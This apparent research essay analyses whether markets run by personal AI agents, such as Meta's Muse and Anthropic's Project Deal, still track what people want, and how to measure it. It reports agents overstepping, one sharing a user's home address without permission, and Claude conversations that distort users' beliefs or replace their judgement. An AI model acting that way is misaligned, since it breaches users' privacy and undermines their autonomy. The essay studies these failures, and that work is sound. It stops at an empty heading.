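# Detecting whether the outcomes of systems run by personal AI agents still track human preferences

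## What it means for outcomes to track preferences

A personal agent is an AI system that decides or acts for one person, called its principal, often without asking before each step. It can shop, book travel, pursue a refund, negotiate a phone bill and, in some organisations, cast a vote. When many people have such agents, the agents' decisions combine into an aggregate outcome, such as a price, an allocation of scarce goods or a list of proposals that pass. The question is whether those outcomes still match what the principals want, and how anyone could find out.

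Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) lists "selling a car for more" among the things that Muse, the company's personal agent, can do for its user. If the buyer also has an agent, with instructions to pay less, the two agents cannot both succeed. If a few million people trade cars this way for a year, prices will settle, some cars will go unsold, dealers will restock based on what the agents picked, and some owners will do better than others. Every owner will be able to read a log in which their agent looks diligent, but none will be able to tell from it whether the market gave people the cars they wanted on terms they would accept. Pooling the logs would not help much, because they record what the agents did and only a little of what the people wanted.

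No market runs like that yet, though some of its parts exist. Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*). Six weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent. Shopping was the most common use. *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes him as saying that more than a quarter of users shopped with Muse and that the average purchase was over $200. If each of those shoppers bought only once, they spent at least half a billion dollars in total. About a quarter of Muse's users use it daily, according to Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption*.

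These are a company's own figures from an earnings call, and people who sign up for a free app may not let it shop for them. A public-radio report, KIOS's *AI agents can save you money*, cites surveys in which shoppers' trust in agents falls sharply at checkout. It also cites Black Friday traffic data showing that visits to retailers by agents grew 47%, while visits by humans grew 28%. Eric Schmitt, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Marketing Brew that it was "too soon to tell" how many people would use agents to shop.

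Meta's goal is clearer. Zuckerberg spoke of "billions of Muses in a network" working together for people and businesses, and Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* quotes him as saying that Meta is not charging everyone up front partly to establish that network. He expects to profit later from a small fee on transactions, according to International Business Times' *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses*. For now, Meta promises that Muse will ask before it sends an email or makes a purchase. But The Conversation's *Meta wants AI agents to handle your daily tasks* points out that users can change how often the agent has to ask, and people who have had a few good results may well let it ask less often.

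### Why markets and states have served people at all

The worry about aggregate outcomes comes from a broader argument about AI and human influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives two reasons why economies and states broadly, if imperfectly, give people what they want. One is that people deliberately steer these systems by voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that the systems have needed people. For example, people can get a cup of coffee because farmers, logistics workers and baristas work for pay, and they can afford it because they are paid for their own work. Labour has received around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%.

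Dependence on human work helps keep outcomes in line with human preferences without anyone intending it, so the effect is easy to miss. It also disappears if AI does the work. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has little incentive to ensure that its citizens have a say. People also influence outcomes deliberately, through purchases and votes, and personal agents change how this works. The purchase or vote is still made in the person's name, but the agent makes the choice, and how well that choice reflects what the person wants depends on the agent.

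Kulveit and colleagues add that a whole system can move away from human interests "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals". If that is right, certifying agents one by one will not show whether outcomes still track preferences. The usual economic measures will not show it either, since output could grow quickly while less and less of it serves anyone's needs. They propose new measures, including the AI share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and the amount of AI spending without supervision. These all measure how much AI systems decide rather than whether people like the results, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that many systems have no external reference points to measure against.

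This argument rests mainly on a proposed mechanism, with a few macroeconomic statistics to support it. Nobody has seen a modern economy that doesn't need human labour, so we don't know how much markets and states have served people because the economy needed their labour, and how much because of votes, law and custom.

*Gradual Disempowerment* lists among its remedies AI delegates that would faithfully argue for people's interests and keep pace with the competition that is pushing humans out. A few months later, the paper's lead author explained in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* why he did not think this would be enough (Kulveit, 2025). He imagines a world where humans hold 60% of the agency, corporations 20% and states 20% (the numbers are only illustrative), and every human is given a loyal AI representative. Individuals gain ground if corporations and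 states don't get representatives too, but he finds it strange to expect that they won't. Events so far support him, at least for small firms. Meta has already extended Muse to them, and International Business Times puts the potential market at about 200 million business owners.

If everyone has representatives, some will be much stronger than others because some principals can pay for more computation. Large companies can already hire better lawyers, but Kulveit argues that a company today relies on human brains, so a person who takes it to court can sometimes outwit it. Someone represented by a cheap model may not have that chance against an expensive one. He also expects a single corporation's AI systems to share information and act together, while millions of individual agents with different users' aims struggle to coordinate. Both effects would reduce individuals' relative influence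 even as their tools improved. He adds, pointing to a later post, that economic solutions to the problem tend to ignore where human preferences come from. If AI systems help form the wants that representatives then serve, faithful service is weaker evidence than it seems that outcomes track human preferences.

He hopes that representatives help at the margin, and he prefers a world in which people have them to one in which only companies and states do. He thinks that people also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens. He calls the claim about unequal agents a bet. His research group had begun experiments in which AI systems bargained with one another, but cut them back to almost nothing for lack of money, so the size of the effect was still an open empirical question in mid-2025.

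### Congruence, responsiveness and drift

"Outcomes match preferences" can mean two things, and a system can have one without the other. Congruence is how closely outcomes match what people want at a given time. Responsiveness is whether outcomes would change if people's preferences changed.

Say that a thousand households let agents choose their electricity contracts every spring. In the first year 600 of them want renewable power, even at a slightly higher price, and 400 want whatever is cheapest. The agents have no idea who wants what. Each takes the top offer on whichever comparison site it happens to use, and by chance 600 of them, a random 600, use a site that puts a renewable contract first. A survey finds that 60% want renewable power and the register shows that 60% have it. As a total, this is perfect congruence. (Household by household it is poor. About 360 of those who want renewable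 power get it, and about 160 of those who want the cheapest contract, so only 520 in 1,000 have what they want.)

Over the winter prices rise, and the number of principals who want the renewable contract falls to 300. The agents go back to the same sites and again sign 600 renewable contracts. If *p* is the share of principals who want an outcome and *q* is the share who get it, the gap |*q* − *p*| has grown from 0 to 30 percentage points. Responsiveness, the change in *q* for each point of change in *p*, is 0/30, or zero. It was also zero in the first year, but it couldn't be measured until preferences changed.

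The opposite failure is also possible. Agents that read their principals correctly but lean towards renewable power by a constant amount might sign up 80% of them for it when 60% want it, and 50% when 30% do. Sign-ups then change point for point with preferences but are never congruent with them, because they are always 20 points too high.

Outcomes track preferences when congruence and responsiveness both hold over time. Drift is a growing gap between aggregate outcomes and principals' preferences. The agents with a constant lean do not track preferences, but they do not drift either, because their gap stays at 20 points. Detecting drift requires at least two readings, and preferably many more, since two readings can differ by chance.

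Responsiveness is harder to observe than congruence because it concerns what would happen if preferences changed. An investigator can wait for preferences to change on their own, or change the instructions in a random sample of accounts and see whether purchases follow. The experiment only shows whether individual agents respond, and a market in which everyone changed course at once might behave quite differently. Congruence can also improve because preferences shift toward outcomes. For example, households that have lived with renewable contracts for two years may come to like them, even though no agent has responded to anything.

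Markets add another complication because principals want incompatible things. No price for a used car satisfies both the buyer's wish to pay less and the seller's wish to get more. In such cases, it makes sense to check who ended up with the car and whether both sides would take the same deal again.

### Three things to compare an outcome with

Everything above takes "what people want" as given, but the phrase can mean at least three things: the instruction the principal gave, the principal's approval after the fact, or the principal's considered preference, which is what they want after receiving balanced information and time to discuss it.

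A single purchase can show the difference between a person's instruction, her satisfaction with the result, and her considered preference. Suppose a woman tells her agent to buy a washing machine for under $500, with delivery by Friday. A noisy machine at $480 meets the instruction exactly, but the agent buys a quiet one for $520 that arrives on Thursday. She notices the extra $20 but is pleased with the machine. If she had read the test reports and talked the choice over with her partner for an evening, she would have waited a week and paid $610 for a model that lasts twice as long. An evaluator who checks the log against her instruction would record a failure, while one who asks her would record a success. The agent also failed to meet her considered preference, because it spent too little.

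Something similar already happens with real agents. Bob Lindsey, who appears in the KIOS report, asked the agent Muse to clear out his old emails. Muse found that a shop had cut the price of shirts he had just bought, and it suggested wording for a request that got him $54.11 back. He was delighted, though he had not asked for this help. Another user objected when his agent gave his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without permission, a case that very likely no instruction had covered.

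Instructions are easy to check because they are already in the log, but they omit most of what matters. Approval captures some of what they omit, but it is limited by what the principal knows. The woman with the quiet machine, for example, has never heard of the one at $610. Considered preference accounts for this ignorance, but somebody has to decide which information counts as balanced. It also describes what she would want after spending an evening learning about washing machines, which she got an agent to avoid doing. A gap between a purchase and the buyer's considered preference therefore doesn't prove that the agent failed her.

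The market may correct some of the ways agents fail people. Schmitt told Marketing Brew that it "won't take much buyer's remorse to sour people" on agents, and if he is right, agents that serve people badly will lose their users. But this depends on people regretting a purchase, so it does nothing about better deals they never saw or results that no single purchase caused.

### How faithful agents can add up to a bad result

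*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents which each pursue their own objective competently can still produce inefficient, biased or unstable results together. It is a position paper, and the experiments it draws on are mostly simulations that lack some feature of a real society of agents, such as conflicting aims or large numbers of agents. The paper shows that such failures can happen, but not how often they would happen in a live market.

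The combined outcome of many agents' decisions can go wrong in four main ways. Agents can differ in quality, so that people with stronger ones get better terms or scarce appointment slots, a possibility relevant to the marketplace experiment that the AI company Anthropic ran in 2025. Many agents can make the same mistake in the same direction (a shared error), which does not cancel out when their decisions are combined. Agents can influence one another, as when an unsure agent copies confident peers, and Lee and colleagues cite work in which groups of agents developed strong collective biases although the individual agents had none. Finally, AI systems can change what people want (a preference shift), so that outcomes match preferences because the preferences have changed.

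Attempts to detect these failures fall into three groups. The most direct approach is to ask principals afterwards whether they approve of a sample of their agents' decisions. The share they approve is the endorsement rate. It takes little effort to measure and uses the principals' own judgement, but they can only judge what they can see.

Another approach is to compare aggregate outcomes with a benchmark, a measure of preferences that does not pass through the agents. This can be an opinion survey, a vote that people cast themselves, or a deliberative panel, in which a random sample of people hear balanced evidence and discuss it before they answer. A benchmark can expose a shared error that every principal has approved without noticing, but it is difficult to find one that covers the same decisions and people as the agents.

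The remaining family of methods tests the preferences themselves. Investigators keep some people, chosen at random where possible, from using the agents, and compare what this holdout group wants with what the users want. Without this comparison, a rising endorsement rate could mean either that the agents have improved or that people have got used to them. The comparison has to begin while there are still enough people without an agent to form the holdout group.

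## Asking people about their agents' deals: Anthropic's marketplace of 2025

In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a week-long classifieds market among 69 volunteers from its San Francisco staff (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude agents did all the buying and selling, and afterwards the company asked the employees what they thought of the deals. The experiment is a good test of asking principals for approval after the fact, because some employees had a weaker agent, and Anthropic knew this but the employees did not.

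### One set of interviews, four markets

Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes, asking what they wanted to sell and for how much, what they might buy and what they would pay, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Anthropic turned the answers into each agent's standing instructions. One employee told his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it repeatedly did so in its listings.

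From then on, nobody could step in. The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging platform, taking turns in random order. On its turn, an agent could list an item, bid for someone else's or close a deal without asking its principal for approval. Anthropic adds that it doesn't think agents should work this way outside an experiment. Each participant had a budget of $100. At the end, the company gave them a gift card for that amount, plus whatever their agent had earned and minus whatever it had spent.

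Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time, with the same people, belongings and instructions. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In Runs B and C, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

Participants could watch Runs A and B on Slack, but they did not know which run was real or how the runs differed. After the trading ended, Anthropic showed everyone their results from all four runs and gave them a survey, which 61 of the 69 participants started and 52 finished. The company revealed that Run A was the real one only after the survey, and people then brought in their things and swapped them. Because of this timing, anyone rating a bundle of purchases and sales could not rule out that it was the one they would end up with.

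### What the stronger model was worth

In Run A, where everyone had Opus, the 69 agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The evidence about the two models comes mainly from Runs B and C, where people got one of the two at random. Anthropic compared each person's results between these two runs, so the comparison isn't skewed by some people having nicer things to sell. People completed an average of 2.07 more deals when they had Opus (p = 0.001, meaning a gap this large would occur about one time in a thousand if the model made no difference). An item was also 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell when Opus offered it, but this result narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

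Anthropic compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four runs. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller (p = 0.030), and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer (p = 0.015). The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so each gap is about an eighth of the mean. Some gaps were much larger. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when the seller's agent ran on Opus and for $38 when it ran on Haiku.

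The price estimates may be a little high. Although Opus was assigned at random, the completed deals were not a random selection, and Anthropic notes that Opus agents may have found better opportunities to begin with.

Run A's 186 deals come to 5.4 per participant, counting each deal once for the buyer and once for the seller. Someone who made that many deals, half of them sales, would end the week about $14 better off with Opus than with Haiku. The two extra deals are harder to value, because an agent can close deals that do little for its principal. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) compares 13 language models as negotiators. The model with the highest agreement rate (99.9%) scored only 0.52 on a measure of how much of the available gain it captured, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.69.

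Weaker agents also got worse prices in simulations. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and houses, each as both buyer and seller. They then matched a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, against three weaker ones. Compared with deals in which both sides used the strong model, sellers with a weak agent earned 9.5% less on average and 14% less in the worst case, while buyers with a weak agent paid up to 2% more. The simulations had no human principals and used models that are now well out of date, so the percentages probably won't carry over to current agents.

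Some of the failures that Zhu and colleagues recorded would have been obvious to a principal. The worst buyer agent, for example, went over its budget in almost 12% of cases. But buyer agents with generous budgets also tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below their budget, and so got smaller discounts. A principal who read the log of such a purchase would see that the agent had stayed within its budget.

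The stronger model does not always win. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) simulated bargaining between firms in a supply chain and found that a model's developer was a more reliable predictor of who gained than the model's capability rank. Instructions about patience in the agents' prompts accounted for 90% of the explained variance in how the two sides split the gains.

In Project Deal, by contrast, people who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not do significantly better. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also started by asking for about $26 more, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic controlled for this. Participants chose their own bargaining styles, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence about models, which were randomly assigned.

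### Whether people noticed

Participants' ratings barely differed between the two models. They scored the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 being even. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. On a separate seven-point scale, people were 0.217 points more satisfied with a deal when they had Opus, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.378). Participants also ranked their four bundles of purchases and sales from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 their Haiku run (p = 0.345).

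Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model "didn't seem to notice" their disadvantage, but added that it had not designed the experiment to study this. Others have put the claim more strongly. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reported that the losers "had no clue", but included Anthropic's caveat. In *The Market Is the Reward*, a position paper on designing markets for AI agents, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) cite Project Deal as having found that few people would notice such a gap.

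The survey cannot support this. Of the 28 people, 17 (61%) preferred the stronger agent's bundles and 11 preferred the weaker agent's. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 35% of the time (p = 0.345), but this does not show that people were indifferent. The 95% confidence interval for the true share preferring the stronger agent's bundles runs from about 42% to 76%, so the result is compatible with anything from a small majority for the weaker agent's bundles to three-quarters of people preferring the stronger agent's.

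How many people would Anthropic have needed? Suppose that the true share who prefer the stronger agent's results is *p* = 17/28, or 60.7%. In a sample of *n* people the observed share scatters around the true one with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To rule out a coin flip at the 5% level, the observed share has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above 50%. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true share has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above the cut-off. Solving for *n* gives

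*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.607 × 0.393)) / (0.607 − 0.5)]²

The numerator comes to 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Dividing by 0.107 and squaring gives about 170 people.

Anthropic had rankings from 28 people. For the result to be significant, at least 20 of them would have had to prefer their Opus run, which happens only about one time in six if the true share of people who prefer it is 61%. If the true share is 55%, the required sample rises to nearly 800. To show that people are close to indifferent, with a true share between 40% and 60%, Anthropic would have needed more than 200 rankings.

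The random assignment also wasted some of the sample. Each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku in each mixed run, so about half would get the same model twice, and their rankings couldn't help compare the models. Anthropic would have needed about 340 people to get 170 useful rankings this way. It could have halved that number by giving everyone Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, in random order.

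The satisfaction result has the same weakness. A difference of 0.217 points with a p-value of 0.378 implies a standard error of about 0.25, so the true difference would have to be around 0.7 points to have an 80% chance of showing up as significant. Detecting 0.217 points reliably would take about ten times as many people.

### How much satisfaction a few dollars should buy

Even people who notice everything might not rate their deals very differently. An Opus buyer saved about an eighth of the average price. Suppose a buyer rates her satisfaction one point lower when she overpays by half. If her rating falls in proportion, overpaying by an eighth lowers it by a quarter of a point, which is close to the 0.217 that Anthropic estimated. The data are therefore consistent with people noticing the difference and minding it in proportion.

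Price should matter even less when people rank whole bundles. If a woman's agent gets her a lamp she loves in one run and a stack of paperbacks in another, a difference of $14 probably won't decide which she prefers. The 11 people who ranked their Haiku run higher may have had good reasons, such as getting items they liked more.

Some of the people who preferred the run with the weaker model may have made more money in it. Chen and colleagues ran a simulated market in which principals with the stronger of two Claude models earned 0.67 standard deviations more than principals with the weaker one. If profits follow a bell curve, a random principal with the weaker model still earns more than a random principal with the stronger one about 32% of the time. If the same odds held in Project Deal, and all 28 people ranked their two runs by money alone and made no mistakes, about 19 of them would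 have put the Opus run first. Even that result would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.087).

The fairness scores may also hide losses because the ends of the scale stand for the two parties to a deal. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 meant unfair to the seller, a participant whose agent sold for too little and paid too much would give her sales high scores and her purchases low ones, and her average could still be 4, the midpoint.

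Averages over a whole market have a similar problem, because when one side gets a worse price, the other side gets a better one. If half the principals become a point less satisfied and the other half become a point more satisfied, the average doesn't change. An endorsement rate can reveal unequal agents only if the investigator reports it separately for each kind of agent.

### Seeing what another agent would have got

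A better argument that people will miss such losses doesn't depend on the survey. In an ordinary market, the owner of the folding bike would see a sale at $38 and a log in which her agent listed the bike, answered an offer and closed the deal. However closely she looked, she would have no way to learn that another agent could have got $65, so she might sincerely endorse the sale.

All four parallel markets started from the same interviews and the same belongings, so each person could see what a different agent would have obtained for them. With a survey alone, Anthropic could only have asked the owner whether she was happy with $38, but the parallel runs let it show her both sales. Participants saw all four results before they answered, whereas an ordinary user sees only one, so the survey did not test what an ordinary user would notice.

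Everyone had Opus in both runs A and D, so any difference between a person's results in the two runs comes from luck, such as whose turn came first. That difference is a baseline for the mixed runs. If people's bundles vary as much between two identical markets as they do between Opus and Haiku, nobody could identify the weaker agent from a single bundle, however large its average disadvantage.

A live platform can sell an item only once, but it could replay a sample of negotiations with a different model and compare the prices. The other parties' agents would have to take part too. In *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which employees' agents traded books, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. It again found that the model affected bargaining results more than the instructions did.

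All of these comparisons are between agents. People didn't trade for themselves in any of the four runs, so Project Deal can't show whether the agents got more or less than their principals would have got on their own. The four runs also relied on the same interviews, so if an interview left out something important, every agent that worked from it lacked that information.

### The second snowboard

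When participants met to hand over their goods, one found that his agent had bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. Anthropic concedes that a person probably wouldn't have bought the same board twice, but it also found the choice uncanny because Claude had guessed his taste so well. A short interview can establish that someone likes snowboarding, and even what sort of board he would choose, but it is unlikely to cover everything he owns, and the agent could not ask him once trading began.

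The snowboard counts as one of the 186 completed deals. A study of prices would not reveal a problem if the price was reasonable. Parallel markets might not reveal one either, since agents working from the same interview could buy the same board in every run. But the new owner could see the problem immediately. Asking people afterwards works very well for mistakes like this, where the principal already knows the relevant fact and the agent doesn't.

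In Project Swap, employees in six offices each chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and also ranked ten books themselves. The agent's ranking agreed with the employee's on 61% of pairs of books, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, which may be true, but the agent was still wrong about nearly two pairs in five.

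Chen and colleagues found that outcomes for the 201 participants scored 0.55 by the participants' own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable. About 0.29 of that 0.34 shortfall, or 85%, came from agents' imprecise picture of what people wanted, and better trading could have recovered only the rest. A stronger negotiator mostly moves money from one principal to another, whereas an agent that knows its principal's tastes can make both sides of a swap better off. A longer interview might therefore benefit the market as a whole more than a better model would.

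### Who took part

The participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which also made their agents. They were trading with colleagues they would meet at the handover, and some wrote their instructions with this in mind. One wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler." They were also spending money that Anthropic had given them, which may have made them mind small losses less. Anthropic says that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service, but answers from AI company employees who volunteered for an AI experiment are weak evidence of what other people would think.

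Non-response could also have affected the ratings. Eight people never started the survey and nine more stopped partway through. If people with disappointing deals were more likely to drop out, the remaining answers would look too favourable, and the gap between Opus and Haiku would look too small. The rankings are somewhat less exposed to this bias than the later questions, because all 61 people who started the survey reached them.

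The stakes were also low. Someone who doesn't mind losing $2.68 on a used book might shop around before letting an agent sell her car. A single week gives only one measurement of people's satisfaction, so it can't show drift. Anthropic knew what each item sold for but not what it was worth to the buyer, so it could calculate how much money a weaker agent lost but not which bundle was best for each person. It could have determined that in a bargaining game with known payoffs.

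## When approval and benefit come apart: a bargaining game and a study of Claude users

In a bargaining game with known payoffs, researchers can compare what people think of an AI system with what it earns them. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) ran such a game online with 243 people in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips in each of four colours. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but the experimenters gave each player private values for the other three colours. Players could gain by trading chips they valued less for chips they valued more.

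On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software picked one of them at random. The game ended after nine turns. Players earned a bonus equal to their average gain, or surplus, over three games, about $4.50. Since the experimenters had set every value, they could calculate the largest total surplus a group could have reached and compare its actual surplus with that maximum. In an earlier study, groups without AI had reached 53.7% of the maximum.

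### Preferring the help that earned less

Participants played one game with each of three kinds of AI help, in random order. All three kinds used the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On every turn, participants could use the AI or play without it, and the other players could not see which they chose.

| Mode | What happens when a player uses it | Share who preferred it | Change in group surplus compared with no AI |
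|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | The AI recommends a move, and the player accepts, edits or ignores it | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | The player drafts a move, the AI comments, and the player decides | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | The AI chooses and makes the move, and the player cannot stop it | 19% | +0.084 |

The preferences are answers to a question about which mode people would use if they played again. The remaining 21% wanted none of them.

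Only the Delegate's gain was statistically significant (p = 0.033), and it was no longer significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three modes (p = 0.10). The estimated gain of 0.084 (95% confidence interval about 0.006 to 0.162) also looks too large. In simulated games with AI agents in all three seats, the agents reached 0.595, which is 0.058 better than people. In the Delegate games, people let the AI handle only about half of their proposals and a quarter of their replies. It would be odd if using the AI part of the time helped more than using it all the time, so chance may have inflated the estimate.

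The comparison with no AI is also weak because the all-human groups came from the earlier study, so players weren't randomly assigned to play with or without AI. The comparison between modes is better because every group played all three in random order. Groups scored 0.078 higher with the Delegate than with the Advisor. Based on how much scores varied between groups, the standard error of that difference should be roughly 0.03, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the modes also differed in time pressure. Players had sixty seconds to make a proposal, and the AI took more than ten seconds to reply. With the Advisor or the Coach, players had to read the reply and decide in the remaining time, whereas the Delegate made the move for them.

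### What people did to the AI's offers

The AI proposed larger trades than people did, typically 12 or 13 chips compared with about 10. The earlier study had found that people trade cautiously and prefer one-for-one swaps, which seem fair but limit what a group can gain. In the Advisor games, players asked for a recommendation on 55% of their proposals. They submitted 71% of these recommendations unchanged and edited the rest. About half of the edits made the trade smaller, and 37% made it larger. The Coach had even less influence. After reading its comments, 31% of users changed an offer. When replying to someone else's offer, users kept their first answer 96% of the time.

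Zhu and colleagues call this a human filter and argue that the Delegate did better because it bypassed the filter. People did dilute the offers, but their edits explain little of the gap between the two modes. The average edit removed only 0.58 chips from a trade. A completed trade that began with the AI was worth $3.20 to the two parties together in Advisor games and $3.29 in Delegate games, and the number of such trades was almost the same. The trades that people proposed by hand differed much more, at $2.68 in Advisor games and $3.11 in Delegate games. When the value per trade is multiplied by the number of trades, the trades proposed by hand account for nearly nine-tenths of the difference in total surplus.

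People's own proposals were better when the alternative was a Delegate, but the reason is not obvious. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's unedited offers improved the trades available to everyone. Their evidence is that players in the Delegate game who never used the AI for a proposal earned 21.6% more than players in the all-human groups, and slightly more than those who did delegate. If agents really help people who negotiate without one, that would ease the worry that agents will exploit them.

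But the evidence for this is weak. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.054, or 0.16 after correction), and these players had chosen to go without help. Advisor games had about as many successful AI proposals, of about the same value, yet people who played those games by hand did no better than the all-human groups. Zhu and colleagues think self-selection explains at least part of the result. Good bargainers may have been especially keen to play by hand when the only alternative was to give up control, which would also explain why the trades made by hand in Delegate games were so good. And since nobody knew who was using AI, we don't know whether people would have accepted the same offers if they had known an agent was making them.

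### What control might be worth

The people who preferred the Advisor were not necessarily making a mistake. One explained, "I also like that I still have full control." Based on the estimated difference in surplus, that control cost a player roughly 60 to 70 cents a game, which someone who enjoys bargaining might happily pay. Zhu and colleagues point to other benefits that surplus doesn't measure. Evenly balanced trades can build trust between people who will deal with each other again, though strangers in a nine-turn game will not. Someone who delegates a negotiation at work may also have to answer for a mistake she never had a chance to catch.

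But the players didn't know how much surplus they gave up by keeping control. The instructions deliberately left out that the AI bargained better than people, and nobody could have learned it from one game in each mode. Scores typically differed by about 0.21 from group to group, far more than the 0.078 difference between the Advisor and the Delegate. So the 44% includes some people who value control more than the surplus they gave up and others who didn't know they were giving any up. To separate them, an investigator could tell players what people earn on average in each mode and ask again. Those who still chose the Advisor would be expressing a preference for control, and their lower surplus would not be evidence that the Advisor served them badly.

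The question was also about kinds of help, not particular trades. A player might hate being unable to intervene but still approve of every trade the Delegate made for her. So a survey of whether players endorsed the trades could have favoured the Delegate, even though most people did not want to use it again.

### Conversations that users liked

People can also approve of help that harms them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values.

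A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. Claude might confirm a user's belief that intelligence agents are stalking him, which could distort his picture of reality. It might tell a user that her partner is a narcissist and that she must leave, replacing her judgement with its own. Or it might write every message to a romantic interest for the user to send word for word, including the emojis, and specify how many hours to wait before sending.

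A small model (Claude Haiku 4.5) first discarded conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical work. A larger one (Claude Opus 4.5) then rated the rest for each kind of potential harm on a four-level scale from none to severe. When it rated the potential moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent.

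Severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Including moderate cases, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Signs of actual harm involving beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the whole sample), and signs of actual harm involving actions appeared in 0.018% (about 270). The classifier found no case in which a user's value judgement had demonstrably gone wrong.

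These rates are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a classifier that labeled every conversation "mild" would fail only on those that people had rated severe. Small error rates also matter because severe cases are so rare. If the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the severe cases of reality distortion would be mistakes. Other errors would lower the rates. The first model discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, and users who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

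### Ratings before and after regret

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, which is the most useful finding for anyone planning an endorsement survey. The pattern held for all three kinds of harm and in every subject area, so it does not simply reflect people rating relationship advice more generously than computer code.

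When there were signs that a user had acted against her own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't hers, the share of thumbs-up was well below average. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude said things like "it wasn't me" and wished they had trusted their intuition. But when there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs, the share of thumbs-up was still above average. Most of these users still expressed belief in them, not regret, although some had already ended relationships or lost money.

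The data fit the idea that people may approve of bad advice until they see its consequences, but they don't establish it. The study did not follow anyone over time, and the low ratings for regretted actions are partly a result of the method. The classifier often identified these cases from expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. A study could test whether approval falls by asking the same people about the same advice before and after they see its consequences.

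Voluntary ratings have other weaknesses. Most users never give any, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. A rating covers a whole conversation, so it might reflect one helpful answer among several bad ones. We also can't know how the same user would have rated a more careful reply.

These problems get worse if someone uses the ratings to look for drift. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. Claude may have changed, or users may have begun to confide in it more. Fewer people may also have bothered to complain about simple failures as the models improved, so that emotional conversations made up more of the rated ones. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

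Approval also matters because AI companies use it in training. They commonly train a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would like, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and used the model to select among them. This made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common, although the users' ratings would suggest a stronger bias towards them. If a company trained its agents directly on endorsement, the endorsement rate could rise because the agents had learned what people approve of, and it would then be a less useful measure of whether people benefit.

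All of this concerns conversations in which the user still decided whether to send the message or leave the partner. A personal agent with access to the user's email could send the message itself, and the user might read it only afterwards or never. We don't know whether people rate delegated decisions the way they rate advice.

### An email sent as requested

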